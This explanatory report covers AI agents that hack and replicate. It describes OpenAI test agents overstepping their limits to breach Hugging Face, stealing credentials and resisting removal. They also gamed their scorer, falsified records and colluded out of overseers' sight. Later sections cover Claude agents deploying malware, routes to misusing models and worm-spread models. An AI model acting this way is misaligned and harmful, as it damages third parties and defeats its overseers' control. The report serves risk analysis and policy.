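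How often a model attacks computers outside its assigned task depends on its setup. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often its models do this. In preliminary experiments, the rate with the harness and instructions that customers get could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the simpler ones that researchers use. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

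### What OpenAI asked its agents to do

In early July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent receives a piece of software with a particular vulnerability and has to produce a working exploit. The agent proves that the exploit works by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed environment, and switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

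The agents were therefore told to hack only a test program, and only through the stated vulnerability. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face or OpenAI's own systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why they did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

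Many of the tasks were impossible, because the vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks came across each other while looking for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside the company's systems. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

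The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended vulnerability. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running the check, so according to METR the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

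### The breach

The agents reached the internet on July 8. On July 10, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on the message board. Early on July 11, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system.

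About 700 agents took part in all. METR looked at 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of these to July 11. It also describes a self-restarting fleet of agent-controlled processes on 11 machines. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 "workers", the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face. One machine can run several workers, so the counts of 11 machines and 41 workers do not necessarily conflict.

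The self-restarting fleet is the most worm-like part of the attack. But the captured machines ran a small control program that took its instructions from models on OpenAI's computers. No agent copied its weights to Hugging Face or anywhere else. Hugging Face could therefore end the attack by cutting off access. That would not stop a worm like the one in the Toronto experiment, whose model runs on the machines it has captured.

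The agents downloaded four private code repositories and parts of some private datasets. One 731-megabyte file belonged to a hacking test similar to ExploitGym. The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, internal network and messaging system. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the site's public models and datasets. Such tampering would have put the developers who download them at risk.

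eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents got into four accounts on four public services besides Hugging Face. They used one outside account to store stolen credentials and attack files. They also launched parts of the attack from a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, though they did not breach Modal itself.

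### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It then tried to analyze the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. When it announced the breach on July 16, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

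OpenAI did not know either until July 20, a week after the attack ended. On July 19, its monitoring software had flagged odd activity in its research systems, where agents were taking administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. The company confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21 and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. Four days later, it had to shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

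Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that appeared well before the breach. Agents had reached the internet in May. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an internal service as a message board, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Late on July 4, the agents' activity knocked that service offline, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.

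Luck probably helped end the attack. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agents rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed one path. But around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all those that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them, but it does not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. By then the attack was much weaker, so the episode is poor evidence of how quickly a company could remove such agents while they were at full strength.

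### The German wiki and Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's agents had also used outside websites as message boards. In September, Reuters reported that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DSEWiki, a German site for programmers. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes the site as 25 years old and largely inactive.

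According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents began posting there on May 24 and made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16. When a human moderator deleted their pages, the agents made backup copies. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst in early July. OpenAI told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that the company acknowledged that the agents had used wikis and said the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such behavior.

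Anyone can edit a wiki, so most of this activity required no hacking. It is still troubling that the agents kept their pages going despite a person's attempts to remove them, and that the public learned of it only because outsiders went looking.

Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to others. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August.

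In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on a real public registry while trying to reach computers inside a test. Sophos, a security company, argues that a model that strays outside a test cannot tell that its targets are now real. An agent might therefore attack a real company, thinking it is part of the test. This does not explain the Hugging Face breach well, because METR found that the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

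### OpenAI's pause and new containment

In August, after the breach, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

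OpenAI also began to close off its research network and to run high-risk agents in more strongly isolated virtual machines. Its new rules bar these agents from the internet, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of online material. It extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

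OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff saw the message board and let the test continue.

OpenAI is also developing tools to halt tests quickly across all its research systems. The tools will work only on models the company runs, not on a replica elsewhere.

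### Claude agents with conflicting tasks

In August, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents did use self-replicating software. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. Each had to rewrite the same shared Python program in a different language, so they could not all succeed. The agents began attacking one another and deployed malware that copied itself.

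This case is the closest of the 2026 cases to unprompted replication, though only the malware replicated, not Claude. The agents used the malware against each other in a dispute over their work. *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, concludes that agents with conflicting instructions and weak controls may create cyber threats on their own.

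The researchers set up the conflict deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would do this at work. But Anthropic says it designed the experiment to mirror behavior it had already seen in real deployments, and companies that run many agents on shared systems will sometimes give them incompatible jobs by mistake.

### Spreading as a goal or as a by-product

One reading of these incidents is that the agents sought to spread for its own sake. They worked hard to keep their access to Hugging Face, and they protected their messages on the German wiki from deletion. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* refers to "escape plans for future models". OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running a different model found access keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of an internal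 service. Methods and credentials passed from one group of agents to another without any weights being copied.

The evidence better fits the other reading, that spreading was a by-product of pursuing an assigned task. In the transcripts, the agents explained the attack as a way to learn about the scorer. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when their task was harder and when they had more time to work on it. One agent that had coordinated hundreds of others seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once the search there found nothing useful for the test, although its run also ended soon afterward.

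The agents' assigned tasks only partly explain their behavior. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that could only help others, and METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI attributes this partly to training. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and they had sometimes been rewarded for cooperating through unofficial channels too. Training had also rewarded some agents for probing systems outside their task, and they did this more often as training went on. An agent can learn such habits without aiming to spread.

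The evidence about motives has weaknesses. METR's team could not read all the transcripts itself and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze them. At least 96 transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, though only in small tests. Written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives a model. But the agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, so it would be odd if they had carefully hidden a wish to spread.

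The agents' motive made little difference to the damage to Hugging Face, but it matters more for predicting when an agent would replicate. If spreading is a by-product, the agents' failure to copy their weights in July is only mildly reassuring, because copying would have gained them little. OpenAI was already running thousands of instances of the same models and paying for the computing. An agent about to lose its computing power halfway through a long task would have a much better reason to copy itself.

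## How could such agents reach criminals, terrorists or other non-state groups?

The easiest route is to download an open-weight model, which anyone can already do. In laboratory tests, such models have broken into vulnerable machines and copied themselves. A gang, terrorist group or individual that wanted a stronger agent could try to misuse a commercial model, steal a developer's weights, obtain a government-built agent, or take over one already spreading. These routes are harder, and the evidence for them is mostly precedents and expert opinion.

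### Building on an open-weight model

Every model that copied itself in the experiments of Air and colleagues is free to download, and so is the agent software that ran it. The cost of hardware is not much of an obstacle either, even for a hobbyist. The researchers estimate that suitable hardware rents for $5 to $8 an hour for the largest Qwen model and $1 to $2 for the smaller ones, which may also fit on a high-end home graphics card.

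Refusals are a weak barrier once someone has a model's weights, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer can't see this or withdraw the model afterward.

The main obstacle is the models' limited ability. Most of the Qwen runs failed even against simple targets. Air and colleagues used general-purpose agent software and gave the models no extra training, and they expect better software to raise the success rate. The Toronto worm supports this expectation, but it depended on specialist agent software that its creators have kept private. A group that took this route today would need people able to build comparable software.

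Developers can also try to limit what an open-weight model learns about cyberattacks by removing material on them from its training data. This is likely to have a limited effect, because hacking draws heavily on general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. Filtering still has one advantage over training a model to refuse, which is that anyone who wants the missing knowledge back has to supply it instead of unlocking what the model already learned.

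### Misusing a commercial model

The strongest hacking models are commercial, and hostile groups already use commercial models for parts of their work. Dubber and Lazar (2025) collect public reports of this in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units used language models to process stolen mailboxes, translate documents and outline networks. Google has seen Chinese and Iranian attackers ask its Gemini model for advice and apply the answers in live intrusions. Criminals also sell their own services, such as WormGPT, that can write fraudulent emails.

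In these cases, people ran the attacks and used a model as an assistant. The reports show that safeguards don't stop all misuse, but they don't describe anyone building a self-replicating agent on a commercial model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, describes several defenses against malicious users. The company can train a model to refuse their requests, monitor accounts to catch attackers before they do serious harm, and restrict a model to people it trusts. The published history of Anthropic's own policy (2026) includes similar plans from October 2024. Those plans also include separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time, and a rapid response when somebody finds a new way around the safeguards.

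Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker, since the commercial models in Palisade's tests refused only some of the time. But a company that monitors its users ought to find repeated attempts from one account suspicious.

Monitoring should work better against running a worm than against building one. Closing an account disables an agent that depends on it, but someone who has used a commercial model for a week to write an exploit or improve a harness keeps the results.

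Stricter safeguards can also hinder security researchers, because they may ask for the same thing as an attacker. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators analyze the attack on their own company.

### Stealing a developer's weights

Someone who stole the weights of a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra could run it without refusals or monitoring. The model could then copy itself to new machines.

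Many participants in a survey by Halstead and Righetti worried that sophisticated attackers could steal a model, remove its safety measures and then offer elite exploits as a service. A criminal gang could then buy that service without having to steal a model itself.

Developers' defenses are hard to judge from outside. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to model weights, make that access expire, and plant fake weights to reveal intruders. In May 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it required for models above certain capability levels. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so its present requirements may differ.

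The size of a leading model's weights offers only limited protection against theft. Dubber and Lazar list four earlier breaches, including one at AT&T in 2024, in which intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time. An AI company presumably watches its weights more closely than a phone company watches its customer records. But in July, OpenAI's own agents took administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure. Although they copied no weights, the episode makes it harder to assume that a leading developer's internal defenses would hold against a capable attacker.

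A thief would also need hardware powerful enough to run the model, as would every replica that carries its own copy. A stolen leading model is therefore better suited to a worm that runs it on a few captured data-center machines than to one that installs the weights on every machine it infects.

### A leak from a government

Dubber and Lazar think too little attention has gone to the danger of AI agents that armed forces build to plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed one. They expect states to build them because a state that can damage another country's infrastructure can use that threat to coerce it, and because an agent could retaliate even if its government were cut off. They also expect competition to push states to use these agents before fully testing them.

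An agent of this kind could leave its government's control if outsiders stole and published it, if the government gave it to a proxy group in order to deny involvement, or if the agent copied itself out of the place where it was being developed. The Shadow Brokers leak is a well-documented precedent for theft and publication.

The US National Security Agency had the exploit EternalBlue by 2012. Its analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code, and the agency then used the exploit in secret for at least five years. Sometime before 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools.

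The group first tried to sell what it had. In 2016 it announced an auction with a target of $560 million and received bids of about $1,000. Bidders did not know exactly what they would get, could not recover their bitcoin if they lost, and risked attracting the authorities' attention. In January 2017 the group offered individual tools for hundreds of thousands of dollars, found few buyers and gave some of the tools away. That batch did not include EternalBlue, which the group had not yet revealed it had.

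The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017 about the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download. WannaCry began to spread 28 days after the leak, on May 12, and NotPetya 74 days after it, on June 27.

These intervals understate how long the worms took to make, because the leak supplied the missing part for projects already under way. Security researchers had found an early version of WannaCry, with no means of spreading, on February 9. The Russian hackers behind NotPetya had started work in December 2016 and may have had access to the stolen exploits by February.

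Both attackers were also states. Anyone could get the exploit for free, and many individuals probably wanted to use it, but none of them produced anything as damaging in those months. Halstead and Righetti infer that most or all non-state actors who wanted to release such a worm couldn't build one before most machines were patched. Even the North Korean worm had many errors. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and combined seven of the NSA tools, but it carried no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks when the press noticed it. Nobody knows how skilled that developer was or whether others helped.

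The Shadow Brokers leak shows that a government can lose control of its best tools and that others will use them within weeks. But an exploit alone was not enough for most non-state groups, because they still had to build a worm around it.

A leaked agent would do much of that remaining work itself, because it can choose targets and adapt attacks. Dubber and Lazar argue that others could reconstruct such an agent from its weights alone. No single patch would stop it, whereas Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue on every machine that installed it.

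Dubber and Lazar respond to the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to work without supervision, particularly against an opponent who feeds them false information. They argue that computer networks are easier to navigate than physical battlefields because network traffic follows well-specified rules, and that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world without any ability to adapt. The breach of Hugging Face a year after their paper supports their argument, because agents worked inside another company's systems for days without human direction.

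Governments control most of the barriers on this route. Dubber and Lazar urge them not to leak offensive tools in their own operations and not to give such agents to proxies. They doubt that an international ban would work, because offensive cyber tools are cheap and deniable, and a state can't prove what exploits it holds without making them useless.

### Taking over an agent that is already loose

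Each replica of a self-contained agent includes the weights, the harness and the instructions, so whoever controls an infected machine has a complete copy. Dubber and Lazar suggest that defenders could lure an agent onto isolated machines to study it, and a criminal could presumably collect a copy in the same way. Most machines infected by a shared-model worm would contain only the harness.

The available evidence is indirect. Altered versions of WannaCry appeared within days of the original, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents reused access keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Neither case involved a gang capturing an AI agent and giving it new aims.

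Few barriers would remain by this stage. An operator who released an agent on purpose might have protected it against interference, but a rogue agent has no operator, and no company could close the account of an agent running on captured hardware. This route exists only once an outbreak has begun, so it matters more for how the outbreak develops than for the chance of a first one. People with worse aims could take over an agent that somebody released for a limited purpose.

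### Are elite exploits still the bottleneck?

For conventional worms that destroy or encrypt data, Halstead and Righetti argue that the elite exploit is the hardest part to obtain. They think creating one is substantially harder than all the other work combined.

The main evidence that individual hackers cannot write elite exploits comes from the 2017 attacks. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009 on the list examined, and both followed the leak of exploits that the worms' makers could not easily have replaced. Prices also support this view. Brokers pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, whereas a payload comparable to those of the 2017 worms costs about $1,000. If individual hackers could write elite exploits, there are so many of them that supply would soar and prices would collapse.

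Known elite exploits are also rare. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to go through Google's record of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited. It identified about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Their makers were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one prize-winning independent researcher. This analysis is preliminary, and the record misses exploits that nobody has caught. Because security has improved, matching what EternalBlue did would now probably take a chain of three or four exploits.

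There is weaker evidence that the rest of the work is easy once a hacker has an exploit. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months of labor, depending on how many people worked on it. Survey participants put the chance that an individual hacker could turn a published elite exploit into a data-damaging worm at between 0.1% and 10%. If an AI model supplied only the exploit, most individuals might therefore still be unable to build such a worm. But the model would probably help with the rest too, since writing exploits and writing worms both depend on general coding skill.

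AI is now easing the bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti asked participants when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median answers were around 2030. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

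None of the exploits that Anthropic reported for Mythos met all the criteria for an elite exploit. One gave full remote control of a machine without any user action, but the software it attacked runs on too few machines to qualify. Anthropic's experts also used very large computing budgets to produce these results. Halstead and Righetti still think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight version of such a model, without safeguards, would meet their threshold, and they now consider the survey's forecasts conservative.

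An agent may not need an elite exploit, because it can use a different common weakness on each machine, roughly as the Toronto worm did. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this possibility and that of worms that combine many weaker exploits. They say such threats may become serious at a lower level of AI capability than the one they studied, but they leave them for others to examine.

An agent that exploits common weaknesses would let a non-state group skip the most expensive component of a conventional worm, but it could enter only the machines that have those weaknesses. A group that wanted to hit millions of well-maintained computers within hours would still need an exploit like EternalBlue. A slower spread through neglected machines would be limited by the skill of the model, the quality of the harness and the supply of suitable hardware.

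### Who would want to release a worm?

Individual hackers released many of the major worms between 1998 and 2005. Some wanted to prove their skill or cause disruption, and a few wanted money. For about 30% of the major attacks from 1998 to 2023, Halstead and Righetti could not establish a motive. The worms often took little work to develop, with one academic estimate giving two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU and two person-months for Sasser, a worm from 2004.

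Halstead and Righetti attribute the end of this period to better security, and they see no sign that individuals lost interest. If they are right, a tool that restored individuals' ability to carry out these attacks would bring the attacks back. Prosecution deters some people, but an attack would take only one undeterred person among perhaps a million hobbyist hackers worldwide.

Profit-seeking gangs have more to lose from releasing a self-replicating agent. A worm reaches more victims than a targeted attack, but it attracts more police and diplomatic attention and may hit the country that shelters the gang. Conficker, which a Ukrainian group released in 2008, infected about 10 million machines and became so notorious that its owners never used it for a major attack. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the American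 company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Collecting ransoms from thousands of small victims also takes a lot of work.

Targeted theft has also paid better than self-spreading ransomware. WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received about $250,000. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one operation and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in another.

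These reasons apply mainly to worms that do obvious damage, and a gang might feel differently about an agent that spread quietly to steal passwords or computing power. Air and colleagues suggest that criminals could want self-replicating agents to keep access to a victim's systems while defenders try to remove them. Conficker was meant to make money but failed because it spread too widely, so a gang that could limit an agent's spread might still want one.

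Terrorist groups might accept consequences that gangs would not. Halstead and Righetti know of no terrorist group that has launched a major data-damaging worm, and they think a group that had done so would probably have claimed credit. It is unclear whether any terrorist group had the skill to launch one when worms were easier to make.

States usually have reasons not to release a worm. It can spread back and damage the country that released it or its allies, as NotPetya did in Russia, and it uses up exploits that are more valuable for spying. War and isolation weaken these reasons. North Korea, for example, has little internet-connected infrastructure to lose and is already under heavy sanctions.

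Halstead and Righetti compared their own estimates with those of four security experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. For each kind of actor, the table gives the median estimate of the chance that at least one would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it could.

| Type of attacker | Estimated number | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
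|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Organized groups, such as major gangs and well-funded terrorists | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Capable states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

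All three agree about individuals but disagree enormously about organized groups. Halstead and Righetti argue that some gangs were very probably able to launch a destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, but none did. This is fair evidence about gangs, which had a business to protect. It is much weaker evidence about terrorists, who may never have had the means, so 4% looks low for a category that includes both gangs and terrorists.

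The estimates also suggest that the people most willing to release a destructive worm are the least able to make one, and so would gain most from AI assistance. A tool that helps hobbyists therefore increases the danger faster than one that helps states.

### Release policies and the case for open weights

Halstead and Righetti also asked how the risk would depend on the way a company releases a model. They described a model that lets moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits, and compared two policies with publishing its weights without safeguards.

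Under one policy, the company trains the model to refuse, keeps the weights private, and protects them well enough to stop a moderate effort by an individual hacker. Under the other, the company gives an unrestricted version to four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers four months before it publishes the weights.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would lower the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage. Participants disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. They generally thought safeguards would hinder individuals most and that sophisticated attackers would get past them. Several doubted four months would be enough for defenders, who have many vulnerabilities to fix and must prioritize them. Some argued that publishing the weights afterward would cancel much of the benefit.

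Only 21 people answered, in the summer of 2025, and some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the study. The results are more useful as a list of considerations than as a measurement.

Anthropic later tried a form of early access. It initially gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organizations that defend software and networks, and it released a version with strong safeguards, called Fable, to the public. Unlike the survey's policy, Anthropic's approach did not end with publishing the weights.

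Early access helps defenders find flaws first, but attackers can also use each fix to locate the flaw it repairs. In one test, Mythos produced working demonstrations of attacks on 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the patch before the attack. Giving software makers early access does little for a hospital that takes two months to install an update, and it does nothing about factory passwords, which an agent without elite exploits would look for.

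There is a serious case for publishing weights, because safeguards and private weights hold back defenders as well as attackers. Halstead and Righetti say it is unclear which side gains more from AI that finds and exploits flaws. If defenders gain more, restricting the models could leave everyone less safe.

Hugging Face is the best example of how open-weight models can help defenders. It used one to analyze a breach after commercial models had blocked the work, and it did not have to send records of the breach to another company. Small organizations that would never be on a list of 150 vetted defenders can do the same. Restrictions on the strongest models may also achieve less than they seem to. Air and colleagues cite a finding by the security company AISLE that small open-weight models with good harnesses match leading models on some hacking tasks.

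However, nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas a company that finds criminals misusing a commercial model can tighten its safeguards the same day. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models no more capable than those already public, and much weaker for the first open-weight model that can hack as well as Astra, because defenders would have no time to prepare for it.

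### Self-replication in the developers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat the ability to self-replicate as a reason for stronger safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required ASL-3 protections for a model with certain abilities leading toward autonomous replication. In October 2024 the company downgraded these abilities to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those protections. According to Air and colleagues, it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether in February 2026.

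Anthropic's reasons are unclear. A commenter in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion, complained that the company had not explained the 2024 change. When Anthropic (2026) announced the 2026 rewrite, it gave the general aims of reinforcing what had worked, improving the policy where necessary, and increasing transparency and accountability.

In April 2025 OpenAI moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" from its tracked capabilities, which can hold up a release, to a list of research subjects. A tracked capability must pose a danger that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved replication because it judged that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough, and it left open the option of moving it back.

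This leaves a smaller gap than it might seem, because OpenAI still has thresholds for hacking. A model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets counts as "High" and needs safeguards before release. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help counts as "Critical". At that level, the 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. An agent that spread by sophisticated hacking would therefore probably cross one of these thresholds.

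The gap concerns agents that replicate without exceptional hacking skill, for example by renting servers or by entering machines with factory passwords. Anthropic's safety policy does not cover cyber risk, as Halstead and Righetti point out, so the gap may be wider there, although the company restricted Mythos anyway. OpenAI may cover part of the gap through another process. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, includes loss of control among the risks it assesses.

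*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, rejects OpenAI's reasoning for leaving replication off its list. It argues that defending only against harms one can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially for replication. OpenAI's position was easier to defend in April 2025, when nobody had published a complete demonstration of an agent hacking a machine and copying itself there. Researchers have since measured how often agents succeed at this, so a lack of suitable tests is no longer a good reason to leave replication out.

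Restoring the threshold would still affect only the company that adopted it, and the models that have copied themselves in tests came from other developers. OpenAI's policy also allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

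## How fast could an agent spread, and what would slow it down?

The laboratory results suggest that copies on data-center machines could double in number in about an hour if every attack succeeded, while copies on cheap household devices would probably take days to double. Nobody has measured either rate on the open internet. The size of an outbreak would also depend on how often attacks fail, how many suitable machines exist and how soon defenders remove the copies.

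### The epidemic model

The standard model of an infectious disease also works for worms, with machines in place of people. Suppose an agent could infect N machines, and I of them currently run a copy. Each copy makes β new copies an hour while uninfected targets are plentiful, and defenders remove a fraction γ of the copies each hour. The number of copies then changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

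The first term counts new copies and the second counts removals. The factor (1 − I/N) is the share of suitable machines that are uninfected.

At the start this share is close to 1, and the number of copies grows exponentially. If nothing changes, the doubling time is ln 2/(β − γ) hours, or about 0.69/(β − γ). Growth slows as more attempts land on machines that already have a copy, and the number of copies levels off at N(1 − γ/β).

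The reproduction number, R = β/γ, is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before defenders remove it, assuming targets are plentiful. The outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1, because defenders are then removing copies faster than the agent makes them.

An outbreak can also die out early by chance. In the simplest version of the model, an outbreak that starts from a single copy does so with probability 1/R, which is one half when R is 2. If an attacker releases ten copies instead, that probability falls to about one in a thousand.

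The model assumes that every copy can reach every machine, which is false for a segmented network. It also treats N as fixed. Patching lowers N, but an agent that learns to exploit newly published flaws, as the Toronto worm did, raises it again.

### From one copy to 11,000

The chain that Air and colleagues ran from Canada to India made three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy kept making new copies at this pace, the total would double every 54 minutes. After twelve hours, or 13.4 doublings, one copy would have become about 11,000.

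Each copy in the experiment attacked only one target, so the experiment did not show this kind of growth. A single chain at the same pace would add just 13 copies in 12 hours.

The total also depends heavily on the success rate. In the container tests, Qwen3.6-27B, the model in the chain, succeeded in roughly one attempt in three. At that rate, each round would multiply the number of copies by 4/3 instead of 2, and 12 hours would give fewer than 50 copies on average. At the 9% success rate of copies of the larger Qwen model, one copy would become about three in the same time.

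Small changes in timing also have a large effect. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop. Shortening each hop by four minutes would raise the 12-hour total from 11,000 to about 22,000.

Palisade published a simulator that makes a similar projection. According to The Decoder, it uses the replication times and success rates from the experiments and assumes that each copy goes on to make others and that targets are unlimited. With the figures for Claude Opus, it projects 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. The simple calculation gives about the same number if 81% of attempts succeed and each takes 45 minutes, within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report per replication.

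Palisade calls this an upper limit because the test machines had weak defenses and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. The total also seems to require every generation to succeed as often as Opus 4.6 did, but Opus installed a weaker model. The projection therefore describes the spread of a future open-weight model, or a stolen one, better than it describes anything in the experiment.

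Harder targets would make each round take longer. An agent that needed 15.4 hours for each new network, the median time for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, would not finish one round in 12 hours.

### Moving the weights

A model with 27 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 54 gigabytes. Copying it takes about 7 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, a reasonable speed between data centers. At 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection, it takes 6 hours.

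| What the agent copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, as in Palisade's tests | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| A 27-billion-weight model at 16 bits | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| The same model at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| A 1-billion-weight model at 4 bits | 0.77 GB | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |
| The text files of a personality self-replicator | 50 KB | Under a second | Under a second |

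Transferring the weights between data centers takes seven minutes, about an eighth of the time each hop took in Palisade's chain. Even if the transfer were instant, an agent would still need about 47 minutes per hop for everything else. On a home connection, the transfer alone takes longer than six of those hops. An agent can avoid the slow upload by downloading the weights from a public site, but it then depends on that site.

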